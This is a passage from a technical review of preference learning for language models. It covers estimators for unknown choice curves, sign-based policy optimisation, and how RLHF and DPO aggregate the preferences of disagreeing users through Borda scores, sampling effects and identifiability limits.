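Kallus proposes three estimators for the case of a shared curve. All use the log ratios of a candidate policy as the index, but they differ in how they deal with the unknown curve.

The profiled estimator fits a new curve for every candidate policy. It sorts the labelled pairs by the gap the candidate implies, finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels in that order, and scores the candidate by the resulting likelihood. The developer then picks the policy with the highest score. Kallus proves that this estimator converges to the right answer but does not show how fast. The fitted curve is a staircase, so the score changes abruptly as the policy changes, which makes the score awkward to optimise.

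The orthogonalised estimator fits a smooth curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar implied gaps. Its loss is designed so that a small error in the curve has only a second-order effect on the policy. The loss is the same for a policy and its mirror image, in which the worst response becomes the best. So after training, the developer checks whether the implied gaps correlate positively with the labels, and reverses the gaps if they don't.

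The ranking estimator avoids fitting a curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. A larger implied gap should mean a higher win rate, so the method looks for the policy whose implied gaps best separate wins from losses. This uses more information than checking whether the policy ranks each pair correctly, which depends only on the sign of the gap. Let s_i be the implied gap between the winner and the loser of pair i. DPO minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−s_i)), while the practical form of the ranking estimator minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−s_i − s_j)) over all combinations of two pairs. A label that contradicts the policy makes s_i negative, but this matters less if s_i is close to zero and s_j is large and positive.

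The ranking estimator can need far more data than the orthogonalised one. For simple policy classes, the error bounds for both shrink at roughly 1/√n with n labels. For one richer class that Kallus considers, the orthogonalised estimator's bound shrinks at about n^(−1/4) and the ranking estimator's at about n^(−1/12), so halving them takes about 16 and 4,000 times as many labels, respectively. These are upper bounds, and the ranking bound applies to the exact criterion, not to the logistic version that can be trained. The rates also require a stronger form of identification, in which any policy that almost explains the win rates through some curve must also almost explain them through a straight line.

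Each estimator learns the policy's direction of change but not how far to move. A final step adjusts the policy to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − 1/b) π̂(y|x)^(1/b),

where π̂ is the fitted policy, and chooses b so that the average divergence equals κ. This takes a sample of prompts but no labels. For a language model, the exact formula would require a sum over all possible continuations, so Kallus mixes the two models' scores for each next token instead, which is a good approximation when the models are similar.

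Kallus leaves open the case where the policy class doesn't contain π*. The three estimators may then converge to three different policies, because each measures fit differently.

### Experiments with a curve that isn't logistic

Kallus tested the estimators on simulated labels, where the true reward is known and the curve can be varied. The labels came from an even mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic curve. At the largest shift in the first experiment, s = 1.5, the curve is almost flat for small gaps and then rises steeply. A gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 94 percent. Someone who converted these win rates to log-odds would conclude that the second gap was more than 11 times as large as the first.

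That experiment used prompts made of 20 random numbers, ten possible responses, a uniform reference policy and a small neural network. Each run trained on 1,000 labelled pairs, and Kallus averaged the results over 1,000 runs at a budget of 0.2. With a logistic curve, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell. The ranking estimator also got worse, though it was somewhat robust to small shifts, which makes sense because its practical form still contains a logistic loss. The profiled estimator did worse overall but was hardly affected by the shift. The orthogonalised estimator had the highest reward at every shift.

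The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model lightly fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The model produced two responses of up to 128 tokens for each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses, and the shifted curves converted the score differences into simulated preferences. At a budget of 0.5, the methods again performed similarly under a logistic curve, and DPO again got worse as the curve became less logistic. This time the ranking estimator was the most stable, while the other two were noisy.

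The second experiment had only four repetitions, 25 optimiser updates per run and 64 evaluation prompts, which came from the same set as the training prompts, so Kallus is right to advise reading it qualitatively. Both experiments generated the labels from a single reward and a single curve. They therefore show that an incorrect curve can hurt DPO, but they don't measure how far human choices depart from a logistic curve or test whether people share one curve.

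### Learning from the sign alone

Zhang and Ying avoid reconstructing the reward in *Sign-SZPO*. Their method is for agents that take a sequence of actions, and it aims for the highest expected total reward, with no divergence penalty or budget. It repeats the following steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and the new policy, and collect a batch of D trajectories (complete runs of the task) from each.
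3. Ask an annotator which batch has the higher average reward, and record the answer as a single bit.
4. Repeat the question for N pairs of batches and take a majority vote.
5. Move the parameters in the random direction if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

For a small change, the difference in expected reward is approximately the size of the change times the slope in that direction. The method uses only the sign of this difference, which shows whether moving in that direction increases expected reward. The developer doesn't need to know the link function, as long as it is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero.

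The batches matter because a policy can win most individual comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. An annotator who nearly always picks the higher reward would prefer the first policy in 60 percent of single comparisons. With batches of two, the second policy wins unless both of its trajectories earn nothing, so it wins 64 percent of the time. Judgements about averages carry information about the sizes of rewards, much as choices between gambles do. But they are harder for annotators to make, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to average over a large batch accurately.

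Their guarantee concerns the slope of the expected reward at a policy chosen at random from those visited during training. With the best choice of step sizes, the expected slope is at most of the order of

√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/( √F′(0) × N^(1/4) ) + √ε_D ],

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of an episode, T the number of iterations and F′(0) the slope of the link function at zero. The last term, ε_D, is the smallest difference in expected reward that comparisons between batches can reliably detect, and it shrinks at least as fast as H/√D.

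A slope near zero means that small changes no longer help much, but the policy may not be optimal, since the slope is also near zero at a local peak or on a plateau. The dependence on d is a serious obstacle for language models, as √d is about 32,000 for a billion parameters. The method also requires new comparisons at every step, so it can't learn from an existing dataset.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with labels from either a logistic or a linear link function. The baselines that rely on a link function assumed a logistic one throughout. One of these baselines, ZPG, is their earlier method, which resembles the new one but uses the link function to estimate the size of each reward difference. The table shows the average final reward over 50 runs.

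| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sign-SZPO* | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the logistic assumption was right, ZPG had a slight advantage. When it was wrong, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while the sign-based method lost about 50 on each. The link function explains little of the poor results for DPO and PPO, because both did badly even when it was correct. The experiments used a single pair of trajectories per update in nearly deterministic environments, so they hardly tested whether annotators can tell which of two policies is better on average when individual outcomes vary widely.

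## What a single fitted reward recovers when users disagree

So far we have assumed that every user has the same reward. In practice users want different things, and the standard methods pool their labels and fit one reward to all of them. With unlimited comparisons, this still determines a single policy. But that policy depends on how the developer sampled the responses and how noisily people chose, and it may not favour the response with the highest average reward across users.

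### A mixture of Bradley-Terry users

Suppose there are three equal groups of users whose choices are almost free of noise. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every user is consistent, but no reward fits the pooled win rates, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, known as the Condorcet paradox, to show that human preferences need not fit a Bradley-Terry model.

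A mixture can also fail without a cycle. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups with these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1. Group 1 prefers A to B 99.3 percent of the time and group 2 only 0.2 percent, so A's pooled win rate over B is 49.8 percent. The other pooled win rates are 52.0 percent for B over C and 57.5 percent for A over C.

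If a single reward had produced these win rates, the log-odds of A beating C would be the sum of the log-odds for A over B (−0.01) and B over C (0.08). That sum is 0.07, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.8 percent. The actual win rate is higher because pooling averages the users' win rates, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds.

A single reward cannot fit these preferences even if the choice curve is unknown. B narrowly beats A, so a shared reward would have to place B above A. Whatever the shape of the curve, B would then have to beat C more often than A does, but it beats C less often.

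### What the comparisons determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that a reward exists. Let P(x, y, y') be the probability that a randomly drawn record has prompt x, winner y and loser y'. The win rate of y over y' is then

P(x, y, y') / [ P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y) ].

The data identify this number for every pair that annotators compare, whatever process produced the labels. They don't directly identify anything about other pairs.

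One reward can represent all these win rates exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every compared pair. The left side is the odds that y beats y', and h plays the role of e^(r/τ). It follows that the odds around any closed loop of comparisons must multiply to 1. In the two-group example, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 0.992 × 1.085 × 0.740 ≈ 0.80, so no such h exists.

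When the comparisons contain no loop, some reward fits the win rates perfectly however much annotators disagree. This is the case when annotators compare only A with B and B with C, or when each prompt has only two responses, as in many public datasets. A good fit to such data is therefore no evidence that users share a reward.

The way the pairs were made can also produce a good fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever each record's winner is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and its loser is drawn independently from another, p₋. The fitted reward is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can produce such data without asking anyone, by taking winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. The reward then measures how the two models differ, which may not be what users care about.

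### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

When no reward fits, training finds the best approximation. Consider one pair with true win rate p, and let q be the win rate that the fitted reward implies. The expected loss per label is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) doesn't depend on the reward, and KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between the true and the implied distribution of the label. Training therefore minimises the average of KL(p ‖ q) over pairs, with each pair weighted by its share of the labels. Pukdee and colleagues describe the result as a projection of the win rates onto the Bradley-Terry family.

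The weights wouldn't matter if some reward fitted every pair, since the divergence could then be zero everywhere. In the two-group example they decide which response comes out on top:

| Pairs that annotators label equally often | Fitted reward of A minus B | Fitted reward of A minus C | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | −0.01 | 0.07 | B |
| A–B and A–C | −0.01 | 0.30 | B |
| A–C and B–C | 0.22 | 0.30 | A |
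| All three | 0.07 | 0.22 | A |

In each of the first three rows, the fitted reward exactly reproduces the win rates in its own data, yet the rows differ on how A compares with B. If users shared one reward, all four rows would be identical, because any chain linking the responses would determine the same gaps.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Developers commonly draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution D. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against alternatives drawn from D. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that under this sampling, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda score when the labels come from people with different preferences.

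The proof is short. For one prompt, let p(y, z) be the pooled win rate of y over z, and count a response drawn against itself as half a win, so p(y, y) = 1/2. The Borda score is

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) p(y, z).

The derivative of the expected training loss with respect to the score r(y) is

D(y) [ Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) − B(y) ].

At the minimum the bracket is zero for every response that D can produce, so

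Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y).

The left side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)). Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who derived it for choices that do follow a Bradley-Terry model.

Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO, whose implied reward is β log(π/π_ref). The Borda score therefore determines the order of the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y), but not the order of the probabilities π(y), which also depends on the reference policy.

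The result holds only with unlimited labels, a finite best-fitting reward, a separate score for each response, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently. In the second row of the table above, A wins 53.6 percent of its comparisons and B wins 50.2 percent, but the fitted reward ranks B slightly higher because the fit accounts for their different opponents. B is compared only with A, while A is also compared with the weaker C.

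Uniform sampling meets the condition and gives Borda scores of 0.524 for A, 0.507 for B and 0.468 for C. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The optimal policy for the average reward gives them 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. The average reward minus the divergence penalty is 4.50 for the reference policy, 4.52 for DPO and 4.58 for the optimal policy. DPO therefore gets only about a quarter of the possible improvement over the reference policy, and it favors A even though B has the highest average reward.

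B is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats both A and C in head-to-head majority votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, lists among the known failures of Borda's rule that it can pass over such an option. The loss in average reward is a more serious problem here, because the margins are tiny and most users would hardly care which of the two rules decided between 49.8 and 50.2 percent.

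### Strong preferences and the choice temperature

The Borda score can differ from the average reward because a win rate can't exceed 100 percent. In group 2, B's reward is five units higher than C's, which already gives B a win rate of 99.3 percent against C. If B's reward were 50 units higher instead, its average reward would rise a great deal, but its Borda score would hardly change.

Without noise, the Borda score of a response is the average, over users, of the share of alternatives that each user ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this share as the cumulative distribution of the user's rewards, evaluated at the response's reward. If a user's rewards form a bell curve, this function is S-shaped, so it compresses very high and very low rewards. In one of their examples, the fitted reward gives too little weight to a minority of students from low-income families who care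 a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US federal aid.

An offended minority can lose out in the same way. Shirali and colleagues imagine that 90 percent of users give one response a reward of 1 and a second response 0.5. The other 10 percent are offended by the first response and give it −10, but also give the second 0.5. The first response has the lower average reward, −0.1 against 0.5, but wins 56 percent of comparisons. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would therefore produce it 56 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent under the optimal policy for the average reward.

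The choice temperature affects how much this compression matters. With a shared reward, changing τ only stretches or shrinks the fitted gaps. With two groups, it can reverse the order. These are the Borda scores under uniform sampling in the example with rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4):

| τ | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.468 | A, B, C |
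| 2 | 0.513 | 0.522 | 0.464 | B, A, C |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.488 | B, A, C |

When the temperature τ is close to zero, each group always picks the response it ranks higher. The two groups have opposite rankings, so all responses tie. At τ = 1, group 2's strong preference for B counts for little more than a mild preference would. The Borda order changes at about τ = 1.6. When τ is large, σ(u/τ) is close to 1/2 + u/(4τ), so the pooled win rate rises linearly with the average reward gap and the Borda order matches the average reward.

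So noisier annotators can produce a better ranking. This helps only if the developer knows that the choices are noisy enough, which depends on how far apart the groups are, and pooled labels don't show that. (The next section covers what pooled labels leave undetermined about the average reward.) Because the noise level can change the ranking, an unknown temperature is a bigger problem here than under a shared reward. A KL budget removes the effect of multiplying all the fitted rewards by one number, but it can't undo a change in their order.

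Compression also tends to help compromise responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the last third have a slight preference for medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefer short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
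| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. They beat each of the others only 50.3 percent of the time, so at β = 1 DPO would barely change a uniform reference policy. The optimal policy would reduce the share of medium summaries from 33 to 26 percent, and DPO's main failure here is that it misses this reduction. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which some people would consider an advantage when the alternative is a response that a large group can't stand.

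Users who know how the developer will use their answers can gain by exaggerating. The FAR.AI talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* points out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. At τ = 1 in the two-group example, group 2, answering honestly, chooses C over A 73 percent of the time, and its favourite, B, comes second. If it chose C over A 85 percent of the time, A would drop behind B. But if it always chose C over A, C would win.

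### How the sampling distribution changes the order

The optimal policy for the average reward doesn't depend on how the developer collects comparisons, but the Borda score does. At τ = 1, B does slightly better than A when they meet each other, while A does better against C. Let s be the share of C among the sampled responses. The Borda score of A minus that of B is

−0.0021 (1 − s) + 0.0545 s,

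which is positive when s is above about 3.7 percent. As Shirali and colleagues found, raising the share of C from 2 to 4 percent, with A and B equally common, is enough to put A first. More labels don't help, since the formula already uses the exact win rates, and neither does better coverage, since every response appears in both cases.

B comes out ahead of A when they are the only two candidates, but adding C under uniform sampling puts A ahead, even though neither group ranks C first. The number of candidates of each kind matters too, because ten paraphrases of C would count as ten opponents against which A does well. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model can express the same answer in many slightly different ways, and that the number of variants in the sample reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people want.

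The distribution can also change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a point by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model changes while developers are collecting data. If they draw each new batch of pairs from the latest policy, responses that the policy produces more often also appear more often as opponents. In the example, training on the average reward would make C rarer, which could eventually move the Borda order towards B. With other rewards, the order could just as easily get worse.

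### A test on opinion surveys

To see how often this sensitivity would arise with real disagreements, Shirali and colleagues analysed Pew Research Center surveys. They treated each question's options as the responses and grouped respondents by political leaning. For each question, they calculated the Borda order under uniform sampling, then searched for the smallest change in the sampling distribution that would alter that order while keeping some probability on every option.

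Of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, the order could change in 306 (20 percent) and the top option in 136 (9 percent). In half of those 306, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from uniform was enough to change the order. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. With four options at 25 percent each, a distance of 0.23 could mean raising one option to 48 percent and lowering the others by a combined 23 points.

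One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" ranked first under uniform sampling, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A change of 0.2 in total variation was enough to change the top option in the Borda order.

Nobody in these surveys compared two options, so the rewards had to come from a model. For each group, Shirali and colleagues set the reward of an option to the logarithm of the share that chose it, up to a constant. If 40 percent of a group chose one option and 20 percent another, the reward gap is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the model assumes that the group would prefer the more popular option 67 percent of the time. This has several consequences:

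- Each respondent named only one option, so the surveys can't show how the same person would rank the others. Someone who is "very likely" to buy an electric vehicle would presumably find "somewhat likely" closer to the truth than "not at all likely", but the formula uses no such information.
- The model gives everyone in a political group the same reward and treats differences within the group as noise. That is the assumption of a shared reward again, only for a smaller population.
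- Setting the reward to the logarithm of the share fixes the temperature at 1. Since the Borda order can depend on the temperature, the counts might be different if the gaps and the noise were both larger.

The search also looked for the most effective change in sampling, which a developer wouldn't necessarily make. The 20 percent figure is therefore the share of questions whose order is vulnerable in this model, not an estimate of how often ordinary data collection gets the order wrong. In most questions, the Borda order agreed with the average reward. Shirali and colleagues suggest that this may be because the groups often gave similar answers, in which case a shared reward would have been a reasonable approximation.

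### Why RLHF can still work

Models trained with RLHF are useful in practice despite these results, probably in part because people agree about much of what annotators judge. If nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, the mixture is close to a Bradley-Terry model and the Borda order is close to the order of the shared reward.

A single fitted reward can also get the order of responses mostly right when users disagree. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B trained on the pooled labels agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, while a model trained with DPO agreed on 67.4 percent. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from training or from what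 the network could represent, and disagreement between users can't explain all of DPO's errors.

Xiao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how developers collect labels. They assume that each pair of responses to a prompt is labeled by exactly one annotator, though different annotators may label different pairs. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beat. The fitted reward therefore ranks a response first if it won all its comparisons. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted reward recovers that whole ranking.

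This is true of the observed labels, but with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single person. Suppose three different annotators label the three pairs in the two-group example at τ = 1. B wins both its comparisons, as it would in a vote of the whole population, only 26 percent of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 29 percent of the time and C 20 percent, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25 percent. The theorem guarantees that RLHF will follow whichever result the labels give. A network trained on many similar prompts presumably averages over such draws, which would restore the pooled win rates and therefore the Borda order.

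The guarantee also covers only the order of the responses. If one response has won every comparison, the size of the gaps between rewards, and hence the policy, again depends on regularisation or on when training stops. If the labels form a cycle, all three responses get the same fitted reward, even though the only label on A and B favours one of them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this last failure and call RLHF's good behaviour in practice "largely incidental", because it depends on developers collecting only one label per pair.

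For data with several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with the majority verdict before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests each one wins, which is Copeland's rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already do this, on the view that minority labels are noise. In the two-group example, majority labelling would rank B first, as the average reward does. But it would also rank first the response that 90 percent of users slightly prefer and 10 percent find offensive, and it would record the 56 percent majority in that case as unanimous.

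Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile divergent preferences, and they cite evidence that it can give minority groups too little weight. Their criticism is compatible with RLHF's practical success, since a model can be helpful on the many questions where people agree and still serve some users badly on the rest.

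## Why anonymous comparisons leave the average reward open

When users disagree, RLHF and DPO can rank responses differently from the average reward. In general, no method can use the same data to find the policy that maximises average reward, because two populations can produce identical comparisons and still have different optimal policies.

### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, every user follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the developer knows that τ = 1. Each label comes from a different, anonymous annotator, and 45 percent of the labels favour A. Both of these populations fit:

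| Population | Share of users | Probability of choosing A | Reward of A minus B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 100% | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Divided | 80% | 0.315 | −0.78 | +0.30 |
| | 20% | 0.99 | +4.60 | |

A's win rate in the divided population is 0.8 × 0.315 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.45, the same as in the united population. But the divided population's average reward gap is 0.8 × (−0.78) + 0.2 × 4.60 ≈ 0.30, so A has the higher average reward in that population, while B has the higher average reward in the united one. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal probability of A is 0.45 for the united population and 0.57 for the divided one.

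In both cases, each label independently has a 45 percent chance of favouring A, so no number of labels can distinguish the two populations. A method that uses only the labels has to treat both alike. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey use only population win rates as input.

DPO returns 0.45, which is correct for the united population. With B's average reward set to zero, the objective in the divided population is 0.13 for this policy and 0.15 for the reference policy, so training makes the model worse. A method that returned 0.57 would likewise make the model worse in the united population.

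The gap between the two answers can be much larger. If the 20 percent feel more strongly, or feel strongly about B instead, the other 80 percent need to change only a little to keep the win rate at 45 percent:

| Probability that the 20% choose A | Probability that the 80% choose A | Average gap | Optimal π(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.562 | −2.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.560 | −0.73 | 0.33 |
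| 0.45 | 0.450 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.315 | +0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.999999 | 0.313 | +2.13 | 0.89 |

### The general result

The same construction works for any win rate p strictly between 0 and 1, and for any continuous, increasing link function F whose values run from 0 to 1. Let a share s of users, smaller than both p and 1 − p, have a gap G. The rest have a gap g that satisfies

s F(G) + (1 − s) F(g) = p.

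For any G, s F(G) lies between 0 and s, so g stays within fixed limits. As G goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, the average gap, sG + (1 − s)g, therefore does too. The observed win rate is compatible with any average gap, and so with any optimal probability of A between 0 and 1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proved an early version of this result for annotators who never make mistakes. In its example, A has a reward of 0 for everyone. In one population, half of the users give B a reward of 3 and half give it −1. In the other, the rewards are 1 and −3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B's average reward is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

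With noisy labels, the frequency of a single annotator's mistakes reveals the size of their reward gap. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that noise isn't enough to recover the average reward of a mixed population. For any method that learns a reward, they construct a population of two equally large Bradley-Terry groups on which the method's error is arbitrarily large, even when it is given the exact win rates. They measure the error as the squared distance between the learned reward and the average reward, after shifting by the constant that minimises this distance.

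Their proof uses a pair in which B wins two thirds of the time. Every user might prefer B by a reward gap of 0.69, or half might prefer B by 6.91 and the other half prefer A by 0.69, for an average gap of 3.11. At β = 1, the optimal probability of B is 0.67 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The example shows that the comparisons don't identify the size of the average gap. It doesn't show whether they identify its sign, because B is the better response in both cases.

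Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking of responses by average reward isn't learnable without information about the annotators. The result holds for any continuous link function when there are at least two responses and two types of user. They call the ranking learnable if some method beats random guessing by a fixed margin, using a number of labels that may depend on the average rewards but not on how individuals' rewards vary around those averages.

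The most general proof dilutes the population with indifferent users. If everyone prefers A by 0.30, the average gap is 0.30. If 99 percent of users become indifferent and the gap for the remaining 1 percent is multiplied by 100, the average is still 0.30, but A's win rate is only 50.5 percent. If just one user in 10,000 has a preference, with a gap of 3,000, the win rate is 50.005 percent, and it takes about 400 million labels to put that two standard errors above an even split. As the share of users with a preference shrinks and the average stays fixed, any fixed number of labels eventually looks like coin tosses, so no single method can recover the right ranking for every population.

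Strictly speaking, that argument concerns estimation. The win rate never quite reaches 50 percent, so the data for the different populations are not identical. A separate proof by Shirali and colleagues, for Bradley-Terry users, does produce identical data. It combines groups with different favourites so that every pair splits exactly evenly, while one response has a higher average reward than the others. This works for any finite number of responses, but it needs many types of user. (They also give a proof based on a robust version of Arrow's theorem, the classic impossibility result about voting.)

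### The role of curvature

The average reward gets lost because the link function is curved. Suppose instead that it were a straight line, with F(u) = 1/2 + u/4. Averaging over users would then give

pooled win rate = 1/2 + (average gap)/4.

A win rate of 45 percent would imply an average gap of −0.20 in every population, and the optimal policy would follow.

But a straight line can't describe the divided population, because it would give a user with a gap of 4.60 a 165 percent chance of choosing A. This line gives valid probabilities only for gaps between −2 and 2. If rewards have no upper limit, every link function has to level off, and the problem returns.

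The logistic curve compresses strong preferences in pooled win rates, as it does in Borda scores. If the 20 percent in the divided population come to favor A by one more unit, the average gap rises by 0.20 but the win rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If instead each of the other 80 percent shifts toward A by a quarter of a unit, the average gap rises by the same amount and the win rate rises by 4.5 percentage points.

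In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Fitting a reward in the ordinary way then recovers, up to scale, an average of the users' weights in which each user counts in proportion to the variance of their own choices, so users who are nearly certain of their answers hardly count.

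Shirali and colleagues approximate the effect of curvature with a Taylor expansion. If Δ̄ is the average gap and V is the variance of the gap across users, then

pooled win rate ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V.

In the divided population, σ(0.30) is 0.57 and V is about 4.6. The second term lowers the estimate to 0.49, two thirds of the way to the true value of 0.45. So a developer who knew V could correct much of DPO's error in this example.

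But V is zero in the united population, and the two populations give the same labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate V from anonymous comparisons. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses over the labels, and its expected loss depends on the users only through the pooled win rate.

### Other ways of combining rewards

Two common alternatives to the average reward as a target are the max-min rule, which maximises the reward of the worst-off user, and Nash welfare, which maximises the product of everyone's rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that both are even harder to determine than the average, because they are ambiguous even when the developer knows every user's win rates.

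Their argument starts from the constant that comparisons never reveal, which can be different for each user. A sensible target shouldn't depend on these constants. In this example, the only change is to add 10 to both of user 2's rewards:

| | A | B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 2 | |
| User 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Product | 5 | 6 | B |
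| User 2, plus 10 | 11 | 13 | |
| New average | 8 | 7.5 | A |
| New minimum | 5 | 2 | A |
| New product | 55 | 26 | A |

Neither user's choices change, but the max-min rule and Nash welfare both switch from B to A. A's average reward is still 0.5 higher than B's.

The general claim is that an aggregate f of the users' rewards for a response must be affine, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. Write **r**(y) for the list of all users' rewards for y. The proof says that f can rank responses the same way for every list of constants **c** only if

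f(**r**₂ + **c**) − f(**r**₁ + **c**) = ψ(**r**₂ − **r**₁)

for some function ψ. Setting **c** = −**r**₁ gives f(**r**) = f(**0**) + ψ(**r**), so ψ(**r** + **s**) = ψ(**r**) + ψ(**s**). This is Cauchy's equation again, now for lists of numbers, and if f is continuous or monotonic its only solutions are weighted sums.

The displayed equation is a stronger condition than keeping the same ranking. Suppose f is e raised to the average reward. It ranks responses exactly as the average does, whatever the constants, but it isn't affine, and its differences depend on **c**. So a stable ranking requires only that f be an increasing function of a weighted sum. Requiring the same KL-regularised policy does make f affine, because that policy depends on the differences in f. Since a developer needs the policy, the conclusion still holds with this stronger premise.

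The argument also relies on one unit of reward meaning the same for every user. If both users have temperature τ = 1, their choices imply that user 1 prefers A by 3 and user 2 prefers B by 2, so the average favours A. If user 2's temperature is instead 2, the same choices imply that user 2 prefers B by 4, and the average favours B. If each user has a separate unknown temperature, the only weighted sums whose ranking doesn't depend on the temperatures are those that give all the weight to one user.

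The result also assumes that f scores a response using only the rewards for that response. Shirali and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to the Borda score, which also uses the rewards of the alternatives. Max-min and Nash welfare can avoid the result in the same way if one measures each user's gain over a fixed baseline response, because the constants then cancel and both rules become well defined. (In his original work on bargaining, Nash measured gains from the outcome if no agreement is reached.) The result therefore rules out applying these rules to raw rewards, but not protecting the worst-off user relative to a baseline. It also allows unequal weights, so the case for weighting everyone equally has to be ethical.

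Passing this test isn't enough when the comparisons are anonymous. The average is well defined if the developer knows each user's win rates, but the united and divided populations show that pooled win rates don't determine even its sign. Pooled win rates don't determine max-min relative to a baseline either. With B as the baseline, the worst-off user loses 0.20 from A in the united population and 0.78 in the divided one.

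### Assumptions that narrow the answer

A developer could assume that no user has a very strong preference. If no user's gap is larger than 2.6 in either direction, everyone chooses A between 7 and 93 percent of the time, and a pooled win rate of 45 percent implies an average gap between −0.53 and −0.01. B must then be the better response, although the optimal probability of A could still be anything from 0.37 to 0.50. With a limit of 2.8, either response could be better. The closer the win rate is to 50 percent, the smaller the limit must be to show which response is better, and a single small group that finds one response offensive can have gaps that exceed it.

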